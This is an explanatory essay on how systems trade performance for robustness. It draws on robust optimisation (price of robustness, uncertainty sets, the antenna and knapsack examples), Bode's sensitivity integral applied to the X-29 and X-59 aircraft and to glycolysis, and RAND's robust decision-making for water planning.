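A system can become robust yet fragile without any planner. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated a population of 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random mutations and competed for space. Two types took part:

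- "Tortoises" competed on their average yield over every possible spark.
- "Hares" competed on their yield after the one spark that had just landed.

Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died. The 50 best of each type had a protected place, so neither type could disappear completely.

Both types evolved compact patches and firebreaks. The tortoises kept a barrier near the corner where sparks seldom landed, while the hares lost theirs and filled the space with trees. For long periods the hares had higher yields and took almost all the places. Then a spark would land in that corner and kill nearly all the hares, and the tortoises would spread until the hares crowded them out again. Without protected places, a community that hares had taken over eventually died out.

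Sparks followed the same distribution throughout, but the kind that killed the hares was too rare to affect selection in most generations. A planner who judges designs by a few good years can likewise overlook a hazard, even if it appears in the full record. Zhou and colleagues call their model a severe abstraction of biology, and the size and timing of the crashes depend on settings such as the 0.4 threshold.

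### When the protection is the weak point

In the forest, damage occurs where protection is thin. Later work on infrastructure and biology describes how the protective machinery itself can also fail. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that most of the complexity in advanced systems exists to make them robust, and that the automatic controls that provide this robustness are the main source of new fragility.

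On the first Ariane 5 flight, a software fault crashed the rocket's flight computer shortly after launch. The backup could not take over because the same fault had crashed it moments earlier. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and was not needed during that phase of the flight. A backup computer protects against broken hardware, but not against a common-cause failure like this one, where both computers share the same error.

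Alderson and Doyle see the same pattern in the human body. Insulin resistance and fat storage helped hunter-gatherers keep their brains supplied with glucose during a fast, but with constant access to food they contribute to diabetes and obesity. On the Internet and in cells, shared standards let parts work together and replace one another, but parasites and attackers can also exploit those standards. Engineers or evolution may then add another layer of defense, which can bring its own weaknesses, a process Alderson and Doyle call a complexity spiral.

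Gene networks often have a *bow-tie* shape, in which many inputs pass through a small core that controls many outputs. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* explains that several paths connect any two genes in the core, so the network can survive the loss of one. But a process that disrupts or takes over the core can affect everything that depends on it.

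Ordinary disturbances may seldom reach a system's weak points, but someone who wants to stop the system can look for them and target them. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested three computer models of how cells control their division, to see which mechanisms were most sensitive to change. The fragile mechanisms included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This agrees with the HOT account, although the sensitivities were computed from models, not measured in cells.

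In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle go further and argue that a highly structured interior and robust yet fragile behavior inevitably go together in complex systems and reinforce each other. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show a related limit for networks with linear dynamics, which cannot have both the greatest robustness to changes in their connections and the best performance in tasks such as responding to signals or filtering noise. A network may still gain a lot of one by giving up a little of the other, as the COLD forest does.

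## How much performance does robustness cost?

The COLD forest gave up 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points of yield to avoid ruinous fires. Operations researchers have measured this kind of loss, which they call the price of robustness, in structures, investments, chemical plants and power systems. The loss is less than 1% in some problems and more than 10% in others, depending heavily on which errors the planner guards against.

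### Three ways to describe what might go wrong

An optimisation problem has an objective, such as profit, and constraints, such as a truck's weight limit. The planner usually solves it with a single set of data. In the problem's *robust counterpart*, every constraint must hold for all the data in an uncertainty set, and the planner applies Wald's maximin rule within that set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed the method in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* for constraints that a plan must satisfy whatever the data turn out to be.

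Suppose a truck has to carry 200 crates. Each is listed at 20 kg but may be up to 2 kg heavier or lighter. If the listed weights are right, the load is 4,000 kg. How much capacity the planner keeps in reserve depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. In the table, d is the largest possible error in a coefficient (here 2 kg) and x is the amount of that item in the plan (here 1 crate).

| Uncertainty set | Reserve | Reserve for the truck | Chance of overload |
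|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 kg | about 50% |
| Intervals | sum of all d × x | 400 kg | 0 |
| Ellipsoid | Ω × √(sum of all (d × x)²) | 86 kg | below 1% |
| Budget | sum of the Γ largest d × x | 68 kg | below 1% |

With intervals, the planner assumes that every crate could be 2 kg too heavy at once. The truck is never overloaded if the 2 kg limit is right, but most of the reserve guards against a coincidence that would practically never happen by chance. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) credits A. L. Soyster with studying interval sets as early as 1973.

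For random errors, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski themselves prefer an ellipsoid, which leaves out the combinations where nearly all the errors are bad at once. The planner chooses a safety factor Ω. If the errors are independent and average zero, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Zhu and Bertsimas, 2025) uses the same bound. Setting this bound to 1% gives Ω = 3.03 and a reserve of 3.03 × 2 × √200 = 86 kg.

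Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the third set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), which also gave the performance loss its name. The planner sets a budget Γ, the number of coefficients that can take their worst values at the same time. With 200 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 0 gives the nominal problem and a budget of 200 gives Soyster's. Bertsimas and Sim proved that a budget of about 34 keeps the chance of breaking the constraint below 1% if the errors are independent and symmetric.

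A budget this small is enough because independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. To keep the chance of violating a constraint with n uncertain coefficients to 1%, the budget has to be about 1 + 2.33√n. That means guarding against errors in all the coefficients when n is 5, 17% of them when n is 200, and 5% when n is 2,000. Protecting against independent errors therefore sacrifices relatively less performance as a problem grows.

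The saving disappears if the errors have a common source. If a faulty scale understated every crate by 2 kg, the truck would be 400 kg over, and only the interval reserve would cover it.

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how hard the problem is to solve. A linear problem stays linear with intervals or a budget, while an ellipsoid makes it quadratic but still solvable. For some harder classes of problem, computers cannot solve the exact robust version in a reasonable time, so planners use an approximation that rejects some robust plans, which adds to the performance loss. For one such class, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that any rejected plan would not be robust if the errors could be π/2, or about 1.57, times as large as specified.

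### A brittle antenna and ninety standard problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's best-known example is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring's signal to minimize the *sidelobe level*, which is the antenna's strongest response to signals arriving more than 20° off its axis. Within 13° of the axis, the response has to stay between 0.9 and 1.

The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018 if all 40 amplifiers are set exactly, which no manufacturer can do. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas with a random error of up to 0.1% in each amplifier, and then 100 with errors of up to 2%. They did the same for two robust designs, both built to withstand errors of 0.1%.

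| Sidelobe level | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal design | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With errors of 0.1%, the nominal antenna responds to some unwanted signals at least 97 times as strongly as it was meant to respond to wanted ones, and its response to the wanted signals can also fall far outside the required range. An error of 0.1% in each ring can produce a stray response of 97 only if the sizes of the rings' separate contributions add up to at least 97,000. In the nominal design these contributions cancel almost perfectly, leaving a stray response of 0.018, and a slight error spoils the cancellation.

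The ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level 3.6 times the nominal design's 0.018, which is a large loss as a ratio. But to get anywhere near 0.018, a manufacturer would have to set the amplifiers to about one part in ten million. Ordinary equipment isn't that precise, so anyone using it gives up no achievable performance by choosing the robust design.

In a second example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a frame of thin bars, fixed to a wall at one end, to be as stiff as possible under one main load. They measured how much a frame gives under a load, on a scale where the optimal frame scored 1.000 under the main load. A stray load only 1% as large, applied elsewhere on the frame, raised its score to 17, and stray loads of up to 10% could raise it above 3,360. A second frame, which they designed with these stray loads in mind, scored 1.002 under the main load and never more than 1.003 under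 any of the loads. The optimal frame gave 0.2% less under the main load because it had no material where that load did not need it.

To find out how common such brittleness is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested 90 linear programs (problems whose objective and constraints are all linear) from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. In the inequality constraints, they treated simple numbers such as 1 as exact and numbers with many digits, such as 8.598819, as measurements that might be slightly off. They solved each problem, then changed the measured numbers at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit.

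In one of these problems, PILOT4, errors of 0.01% could cause a 450% violation of a single constraint. As in the antenna, the cause is large terms that nearly cancel. The constraint requires a total of at least 23.4, and errors that small can cause such a large violation only if the absolute values of the terms add up to about a million.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) then computed robust solutions for the problems that had failed. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the test, worsened the objective by at most 1%, a result they call surprising. This is strong evidence that protection against small data errors often worsens the objective very little. The other 77 problems did not fail this badly, so such brittleness is common but far from universal.

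### Deciding how much protection to buy

Bertsimas and Sim tested their budget on a *knapsack* problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Their problem had 200 items and a limit of 4,000, and each item's weight could be off by up to 10%.

| Number of items guarded against | Chance of exceeding the limit, at most | Value packed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
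| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| about 14 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| about 37 | 0.6% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Cutting the risk of exceeding the weight limit from about 50% to 0.6% lowers the total value by 1.5%, and removing the last 0.6% lowers it by another 4%. Complete protection uses up about 9% of the weight limit but lowers the value by only 5.5%, because the planner leaves out the items with the least value per unit of weight, about 0.85 against an average of 1.40.

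In their portfolio example, an investor divides money among 150 stocks with average returns from 15% to 20%. The safest stock's return can differ from its average by up to 2.4 percentage points, and the most profitable stock's return by up to 29 points. With no protection, the investor puts everything into the most profitable stock, for a return of 20% plus or minus 29 points. With interval uncertainty, the investor assumes that every stock will have its lowest possible return and puts everything into the safest one, which returns 15% on average and at least 12.7%.

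With a budget of 30 stocks, the best portfolio holds all 150, with less money in the riskier ones. It returns 16.8% on average, and the chance that it returns less than 13.7% is below 1%. It has a higher average and a higher floor than the interval portfolio, though its return can drop below that floor. The interval method gains nothing from spreading money because it assumes all losses happen at once. But stocks tend to fall together in a market crash, and then the budget's 1% guarantee no longer holds.

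The right amount of protection is hard to know beforehand on real data. *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints* (2026) tests robust portfolios of S&P 500 stocks on data not used to build them. Portfolios built with uncertainty sets of size 0.003 to 0.047 met the targets for both return and risk. Smaller sets made the portfolios too risky, and larger sets made them earn too little. The acceptable range is wide, since the largest size is about 16 times the smallest, but no general rule gives its position.

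A simulation of military basing shows that a little protection can bring no benefit. In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a computer to assign 20 groups of aircraft, munitions and other equipment to eight bases in the Indo-Pacific before it was clear which bases an enemy would attack. They varied the assumed likelihood of attacks on the most valuable bases, then measured the force's readiness in the worst of 50 harsher scenarios and the loss in the average strategic value of the bases chosen.

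| Strength of expected targeting | Worst-case readiness | Strategic value given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.261 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.260 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.271 | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.309 | 10.7% |

Up to 0.2, the expected threat was too weak to change which bases ranked highest, so the assignment stayed the same. Above 0.2, readiness rose roughly in proportion to the value given up. In Norris and colleagues' results, robustness rose from 0.261 to 0.309 for 10.7% more cost, a gain of 4.8 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. With 2.1% more cost, planners get only about a fifth of that gain. These results do not support the paper's claim that planners can get an 18-percentage-point gain in robustness for 2% to 7% more cost.

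Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar (2026), in *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators*, studied a Californian public body that buys electricity for local residents and must choose power plants and batteries through 2040 without knowing future wholesale prices. A plan based on a single price forecast builds extra solar capacity and relies on selling the surplus. Jaradat and colleagues used Bertsimas and Sim's budget to allow for some prices turning out worse than forecast, and the robust plans built less solar and exported less. They then tested three plans on about 150 simulated price histories.

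| Share of prices allowed to go wrong | Cost at forecast prices | Average simulated cost | Average of the costliest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 8% | $5.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

At forecast prices, the robust plans cost about 6% and 12% more than the plan without protection. Jaradat and colleagues report a price of robustness of about 15% for the largest budgets, but that figure also includes an allowance for adverse prices.

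The robust plans also cost more in the bad cases, but their costs were more predictable. In the costliest 5% of cases for each plan, the unprotected plan exceeded its forecast cost by 1.3%, and the plan with an 8% budget exceeded its forecast by 0.6%. Jaradat and colleagues favor a moderate budget for this reason, and a public body that has to set stable rates may agree. But a body that only wants the lowest bill would do better with the unprotected plan in these tests. The simulated prices stayed close to the range of the planners' six forecasts, so a deeper fall in export prices might reverse the ranking.

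### When protection is cheap and when it is expensive

When many different plans are almost as good as the best one, the planner can move away from a brittle plan without losing much performance. This was true of the frame, most of the NETLIB problems and the power study. When Jaradat and colleagues widened the range of possible prices by half, the plan's total capacity fell by up to 8% and its mix of solar, wind and batteries changed, but its total cost changed relatively little.

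How much performance robustness sacrifices depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a relief convoy's usual road takes 10 hours and a second road takes 11. Sending half the trucks each way raises the average time by 5%, and one collapsed bridge can no longer stop the whole delivery. If the only other road takes 30 hours, the same precaution doubles the average time. In *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) use a method of this kind for deliveries after a typhoon. The method increases a penalty on any road that carries a large share of the supplies until the plan spreads them out.

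A robust design also loses more performance as the uncertainty set grows, as the truck's reserves of 68 and 400 kg show. Better data make the set smaller, but some constraints need a large set because breaking them would be catastrophic or physically impossible. For these, Zhu and Bertsimas recommend a set that contains every value that could occur. They consider a probabilistic guarantee enough for constraints that a planner can break at some expense.

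Without enough slack, the cost of robustness can rise sharply. If all 200 crates have to travel and the truck's limit is 4,050 kg, the nominal plan works, but even the 68 kg reserve puts the load 18 kg over the limit. The planner then has to hire a second truck for any robust plan, which may double the cost. With a limit of 4,100 kg, the same protection would cost nothing.

Feedback often reduces the performance lost to robustness, because a planner who can adjust later does not need one fixed plan for every condition. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) examines a column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers have to fix the column's size in advance, but operators can change the heating and flow once they know the actual conditions. The study considers 28 combinations of load, feed composition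 and chemical behavior. Each of five designs optimized for the nominal case failed or did worse than planned in 15 to 17 of them, even with the best possible operating adjustments.

The cheapest column that worked in all 28 cases cost 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal column if operators could make adjustments, and 49% more if they could not. For engineers who were willing to spend more on construction anyway, robustness with adjustment added no cost, because the larger column could run as cheaply under nominal conditions as one designed only for those conditions.

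A plan that relies on later adjustment can do worse if that adjustment is not allowed. *Exact Methods for Solving k-Delete Recoverable Robust 0-1 Problems Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) considers planners who choose a set of items expecting to be allowed to drop a few later. If they are then not allowed to drop any, the plan's worst-case cost rises by up to 4.5% in one class of problems and up to 15.1% in another.

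### Errors outside the set

An adjustable plan can also fail in conditions its designer did not include. In an example by Zhu and Bertsimas, a power producer expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods and earns 1 for every unit it commits to customers. Covering a shortfall with grid power costs 100 per unit. The uncertainty set allows the supply to fall short by up to 1 unit in total.

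If the forecast is exactly right, the producer can commit all the power and earn 4. A fixed robust plan must allow for the missing unit in either period, so it commits 1 unit in each and earns 2. An adjustable plan commits 2 units in each period minus whatever is missing, and earns at least 3. But one version of the adjustable plan subtracts the whole shortfall from a single delivery of 1 unit. If 1.5 units are missing in one period, which is outside the uncertainty set, this rule, which the fixed plan does not have, calls for an impossible delivery of −0.5 units.

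Zhu and Bertsimas compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a flexible model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. Their remedy does not reduce the guaranteed earnings here. If the producer splits the shortfall equally between two deliveries, the plan still earns at least 3 and can be carried out even if all the renewable power is lost. A planner has to look for this version, though, because both versions perform equally well inside the set.

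A robust plan can also do well in conditions its guarantee does not cover. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) applies robust optimisation to a 50-item knapsack problem. The uncertainty sets that led to good results contained none of the test scenarios, so the formal guarantee applied to none of them. Enlarging the set mainly made the results less variable. Planners may therefore be adjusting the size of the set until the plan tests well, and they cannot treat that size as a description of what might happen.

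None of these studies measures robustness to the unforeseen, because in each one the researchers chose in advance which quantities could vary. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's antennas withstood errors twenty times larger than the ones they were designed for, and Norris and colleagues tested their placements against harsher attacks than they had planned for. Both tests used more severe disturbances than the designs assumed, but of the same kind. The antenna test did not include a broken ring, and the NETLIB test could not reveal a constraint that the modeler had left out. Jaradat and colleagues deliberately varied only wholesale prices, holding demand, construction costs and the weather fixed.

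Zhu and Bertsimas advise planners to test a plan under conditions outside its uncertainty set. Such tests can expose a rule that breaks down when a known quantity moves further than expected, but only if someone thinks to vary that quantity.

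## Which limits remain even when the model is perfect?

Better information would remove most of the losses described so far. A planner who leaves spare capacity on a truck in case the crates are heavier than listed can use that capacity after weighing them. Feedback systems also have limits that remain even when the designer knows the exact equations. A controller that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others, and must amplify them more if the system is unstable.

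### How much of a disturbance gets through

Suppose a gust would lift an aircraft's nose by 1 degree if the autopilot did nothing. The autopilot measures the actual deviation, y, and applies a correction of Ly. Here L is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a signal changes on one trip through the controller, actuators, aircraft and sensors. The deviation is then y = 1 − Ly, so y = 1/(1 + L). Engineers call this ratio the *sensitivity function*, S. With a loop gain of 9, S is 0.1, so a tenth of the gust's effect remains.

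L and S depend on how fast the disturbance oscillates. Every machine responds a little late, which hardly matters for a slow gust. Against a fast one, the correction may lag by half a cycle and push in the same direction as the disturbance, which makes L negative. At L = −0.5, S is 2, so the autopilot doubles the disturbance. At L = −1, S is infinite and the loop is unstable. For other lags L is a complex number, and engineers use the size of S, written |S|. The highest value of |S| across all frequencies, called the *peak sensitivity*, measures how close the loop is to instability.

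### The waterbed effect

The engineer Hendrik Bode found that |S| obeys a kind of conservation law, which later researchers extended to unstable systems:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity, in radians per second (6.28 rad/s is one cycle per second). A system's *poles* describe its natural motions. Each pole p contributes a motion proportional to e^(pt), which dies out if the real part of p is negative. An *unstable pole* has a positive real part, so its motion grows by itself.

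In a stable loop, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. Gunter Stein (2003), in a lecture given in 1989, compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

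Suppose a controller for a stable system suppresses every disturbance below 1 rad/s by the same factor and spreads the amplification evenly between 1 rad/s and some higher frequency.

| Share of slow disturbances that remains | Amplification if spread up to 10 rad/s | Amplification if spread up to 3 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.29 | 3.16 |
| 1/100 | 1.67 | 10 |

In theory, the designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein points out that the loop would then have to follow its design precisely at very high frequencies, where structures bend, actuators lag and computers sample too slowly. He calls the range in which a loop can follow its design the *available bandwidth*, which is always finite.

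The balance also requires the loop gain to fall faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give an example in which it falls only as fast as 1/ω and the integral is −π/2, so the loop suppresses more than it amplifies. This seldom happens in real loops, because each sensor, filter and actuator adds lag and makes the gain fall faster.

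### Balancing a stick

A stick balanced on a fingertip has an unstable pole. If all its mass is at the top, the pole is p = √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity. A small tilt doubles about every 0.69/p seconds, so a short stick falls faster than a long one.

Stein estimates that a person can control the stick well up to about 10 to 15 rad/s. A person who only wants to keep the stick upright does best by holding |S| constant over that range. Bode's integral then gives a peak sensitivity of exp(πp/Wₐ), where Wₐ is the available bandwidth. The table uses Wₐ = 12 rad/s.

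| Length of stick | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Time for a tilt to double | Lowest possible peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 0.31 s | 1.8 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 2.3 |
| 50 cm | 4.4 | 0.16 s | 3.2 |
| 25 cm | 6.3 | 0.11 s | 5.2 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 0.07 s | 13.4 |

At a peak of 13.4, the loop is so close to instability that a tiny imperfection in the person's response makes the stick fall, and knowing the stick's equations better would not help.

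Delay has a similar effect. If a correction takes 0.2 seconds to act, a tilt of the 1 m stick grows 1.9-fold in the meantime, and a tilt of the 10 cm stick grows 7.2-fold. Even with a perfect model that predicts this growth, a correction cannot act before the disturbance has appeared.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its center of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept such instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which adds weight and cancels some of the wings' lift. The X-29's designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speed, but lift acts further forward at subsonic speed, where the unstable pole reached 6 rad/s. Flying the aircraft without automatic help would have been like balancing a stick about a foot long.

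Stein calculated the best peak sensitivity that any controller could achieve. He assumed that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to W₁, the limit of the range in which the aircraft has to perform well. It then stays at its peak M up to the available bandwidth Wₐ and equals 1 beyond that. The first range contributes W₁(ln M − 1) to Bode's integral, and the second contributes (Wₐ − W₁) ln M. Setting the sum equal to πp gives

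M = exp[(πp + W₁)/Wₐ]

With p = 6, W₁ = 3 and Wₐ = 40 rad/s, the peak is M = exp(21.85/40) ≈ 1.73. The military standard required a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45°. A peak of 1.73 guarantees the gain margin but only 34° of phase margin, and guaranteeing 45° would require a peak of 1.31 or lower. A loop with a higher peak can still have 45°, so the formula alone does not prove the requirement impossible. Stein therefore built a realistic loop with nearly the same shape, and its largest phase margin was 35°.

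Asking for less performance would hardly have reduced the peak. Even with W₁ = 0, the peak is 1.60, because the instability contributes 18.85 of the 21.85 in the formula. Lowering the peak to 1.31 would require an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, roughly twice what the aircraft had.

Stein recalls that several design teams used optimisation software that hid this limit, and that they accepted the limit only late in the process, after heated arguments. The X-29 flew because officials relaxed its margin requirements. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests*, by Gera and Bosworth, describes how engineers measured the margins in flight. Stein found the results remarkably close to his theoretical loop.

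### NASA's reanalysis and the X-59

Jared Grauer of NASA, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked Stein's calculation against detailed models of the X-29. Stein's figure of 40 rad/s was right, but his reasons for it were wrong. He had attributed it to fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate, but the first bending motions began at about 70 rad/s, and the computer sampled fast enough.

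Grauer traced the limit to the actuators, which begin to lag at about 20 rad/s, and to the way the controller compensated for them. In one of the models, the controller, actuators and airframe alone had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Sensors and filters cut it to about 16 rad/s. The designers then raised it to about 40 rad/s by adding *lead compensation*, which makes the controller respond partly to how fast a signal is changing. Bode's integral was 9.59 in all three cases.

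This corrects Stein's view that the available bandwidth depends only on the hardware. A designer cannot change the value of Bode's integral but can sometimes spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies. An engineer who used the actuators' 20 rad/s as the available bandwidth would have predicted a peak of almost 3, which is too high.

Grauer then studied the X-59, a NASA aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1 rad/s and its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, both about half the X-29's figures. The narrower range between these frequencies ruled out the lead compensation that had helped the earlier aircraft. Stein's formula with an assumed bandwidth of 25 rad/s predicted more robustness than the detailed models showed. Grauer concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

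The X-59's engineers also had to relax their requirements. Jay Brandon, NASA's chief engineer for the aircraft, reports in *X-59* (2024) that early designs mostly met the standard margins, but the margins shrank as the models came to include more realistic structures, delays, sensors and actuators. The team reduced the required margins to 4.5 decibels and 34°, and planned to monitor the actual margins during flights and continue tests only while they stayed above 3 decibels and 22.5°.

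To justify the change, the team simulated the aircraft with many combinations of errors in its aerodynamics, sensors and delays, and required the probability of instability to stay below 5 in 100,000. That probability did not correlate with the gain and phase margins. This is plausible because, as Grauer notes, each margin covers one kind of error at a time and can miss a dangerous combination.

### Controls that can push only so hard

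Bode's integral assumes that a controller can push with unlimited force and speed. Real controls have limits, so an unstable system can recover only from deviations up to a certain size. Suppose a deviation grows at 6 times its size per second and the controls can reduce it by at most 30 degrees per second. The controls can reverse a deviation of 4 degrees, which grows at 24 degrees per second, but no controller can recover from a deviation of 6 degrees, which grows at 36 degrees per second.

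Stein simulated an X-29 controller with limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. It handled small commands, but once the surfaces reached their top speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. Oscillations involving the same kind of limit crashed a Saab Gripen fighter prototype in 1989. Engineers redesigned its control laws, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

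### A limit inside cells

Glycolysis is the chain of reactions by which cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The early steps use two ATP molecules for every four that later steps produce. A cell that needs more ATP must first use some, so each correction begins by making the shortage worse.

*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) models glycolysis with two equations. High ATP slows an enzyme near the start of the chain of reactions, and h is the strength of this feedback. One unit of extra demand changes the ATP level by 1/(h − 1). The system is stable only if h − 1 is positive and smaller than k + 2g, where k is the speed of the later reactions and g is the strength of a second feedback that acts on them.

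With k = 3 and g = 0, raising h from 2 to 3 cuts the error from 1 to 0.5. Raising h to 4 would cut it to 1/3, but ATP would oscillate indefinitely. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the oscillations serve no purpose in themselves and are a side effect of the tradeoff between accuracy and stability.

Chandra and colleagues prove that no linear controller acting on the first enzyme can reduce peak sensitivity below a certain minimum. In their model, this minimum is 2.41 for k = 1 and 1.55 for k = 3, and adding the second feedback with g = 1 lowers it to 1.37. A cell can therefore become more robust by raising k, which requires more enzyme, or g, which requires a more complex enzyme.

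Their experiment supports part of this account. They grew yeast in conditions meant to lower k, starved it briefly and then gave it glucose without oxygen. Some cells fluctuated before settling, while cells grown on glucose did not. No single cell oscillated indefinitely, and earlier researchers had seen lasting oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions. The model is too simple to predict when a real cell will oscillate.

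### Ignorance and structure

Instability, delay and restricted action are structural limits on performance, and they remain even when the planner knows the system's true equations. A planner can also lose performance because its model may be wrong, but better data can reduce that loss.

The X-29's designers at first favored stability and robustness over good handling, partly because they were unsure of their models. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, describe how engineers corrected the models with flight data and then retuned the controls to improve handling. The data reduced the performance lost to model uncertainty, but the aircraft still had an unstable pole and slow actuators. Similarly, a designer can widen the thin margins of Doyle's LQG controller by tuning it differently, but no retuning changes the value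 of Bode's integral.

Knowledge can still help at a structural limit by reducing the margin a system needs. Brandon's team treated margins as an allowance for modelling errors, wear and maintenance errors. The team could not give the X-59 the usual margins, so it modelled the uncertainties in detail and argued that smaller margins were safe enough.

Engineers can relax the limit by changing the system, for example by fitting faster actuators or building a less unstable aircraft. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. Earlier warning also helps, because Bode's integral applies to controllers that react only to present and past measurements. Chandra and colleagues note that organisms can greatly ease such limits by predicting regular changes, such as nightfall, or by seeing and hearing things before they arrive.

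### Where the theorem stops

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback systems whose properties do not change over time. Chandra and colleagues say that researchers can extend such limits to nonlinear systems, but the definitions become more complicated and many questions remain open. Applying the integral to a military plan, company or government is only an analogy, because none of these has a measurable sensitivity function and people can change their goals or methods partway through.

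Some simpler results do carry over. If cases of a disease double every three days and a new measure takes nine days to work, there will be eight times as many cases by then. This follows from exponential growth, not Bode's integral. The waterbed effect does not carry over in the same way. A health agency that suppresses one disease does not necessarily cause an equal amount of illness elsewhere, and anyone who predicts such a side effect has to show how it would arise.

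## How do planners choose when they cannot agree on probabilities?

A government planning its water supply has less reliable equations than an aircraft designer, and its experts may also disagree about how likely different futures are. Around 2000, analysts at RAND developed a method for planning under this deep uncertainty. They first test plans against many possible futures, then consider probabilities only where they would change the choice.

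### Robust decision-making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replace the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve long-term interests. Their method, *robust decision-making* or RDM, runs in a loop:

1. Analysts and decision-makers propose several strategies.
2. They simulate each strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities.
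3. In every future they compute each strategy's regret, or check whether it meets a set goal.
4. They take the most promising strategy and search for the conditions under which it fails.
5. They add hedges against those conditions and run the simulations again.

The search in step 4 is called *scenario discovery*. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 2,000 futures. The computer finds that low river flow and high demand occur together in 180 futures, and that the plan fails in 160 of those. This combination accounts for 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 89% of the futures where it occurs. The planners then only have to judge whether the combination is likely enough to justify a hedge, instead of assigning a probability to every future.

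*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of this method by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 sets of values to represent the possible futures, then varied the five quantities that mattered most. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technology became much cheaper with scale or its early users learned a lot from it.

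Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depended on two probabilities, that of severe climate damage and that of an economy with such learning and scale effects. The combination was preferable whenever both were moderate or large, so ministers can agree on it even if some think the probabilities are moderate and others think they are large.

A much bigger application concerned the Colorado River, which supplies an area with 40 million people. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation completed a three-year study of the river. According to Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin's Future*, the study projected a median gap between supply and demand of 3.2 million acre-feet (about 4 cubic kilometres) by 2060. Lempert (2016) reports that analysts tested strategies on 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of water supply, energy, the economy, the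 environment and recreation. For Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, the Bureau of Reclamation's *System Reliability Analysis* (2012) used a water level of 1,000 feet as one line between success and failure.

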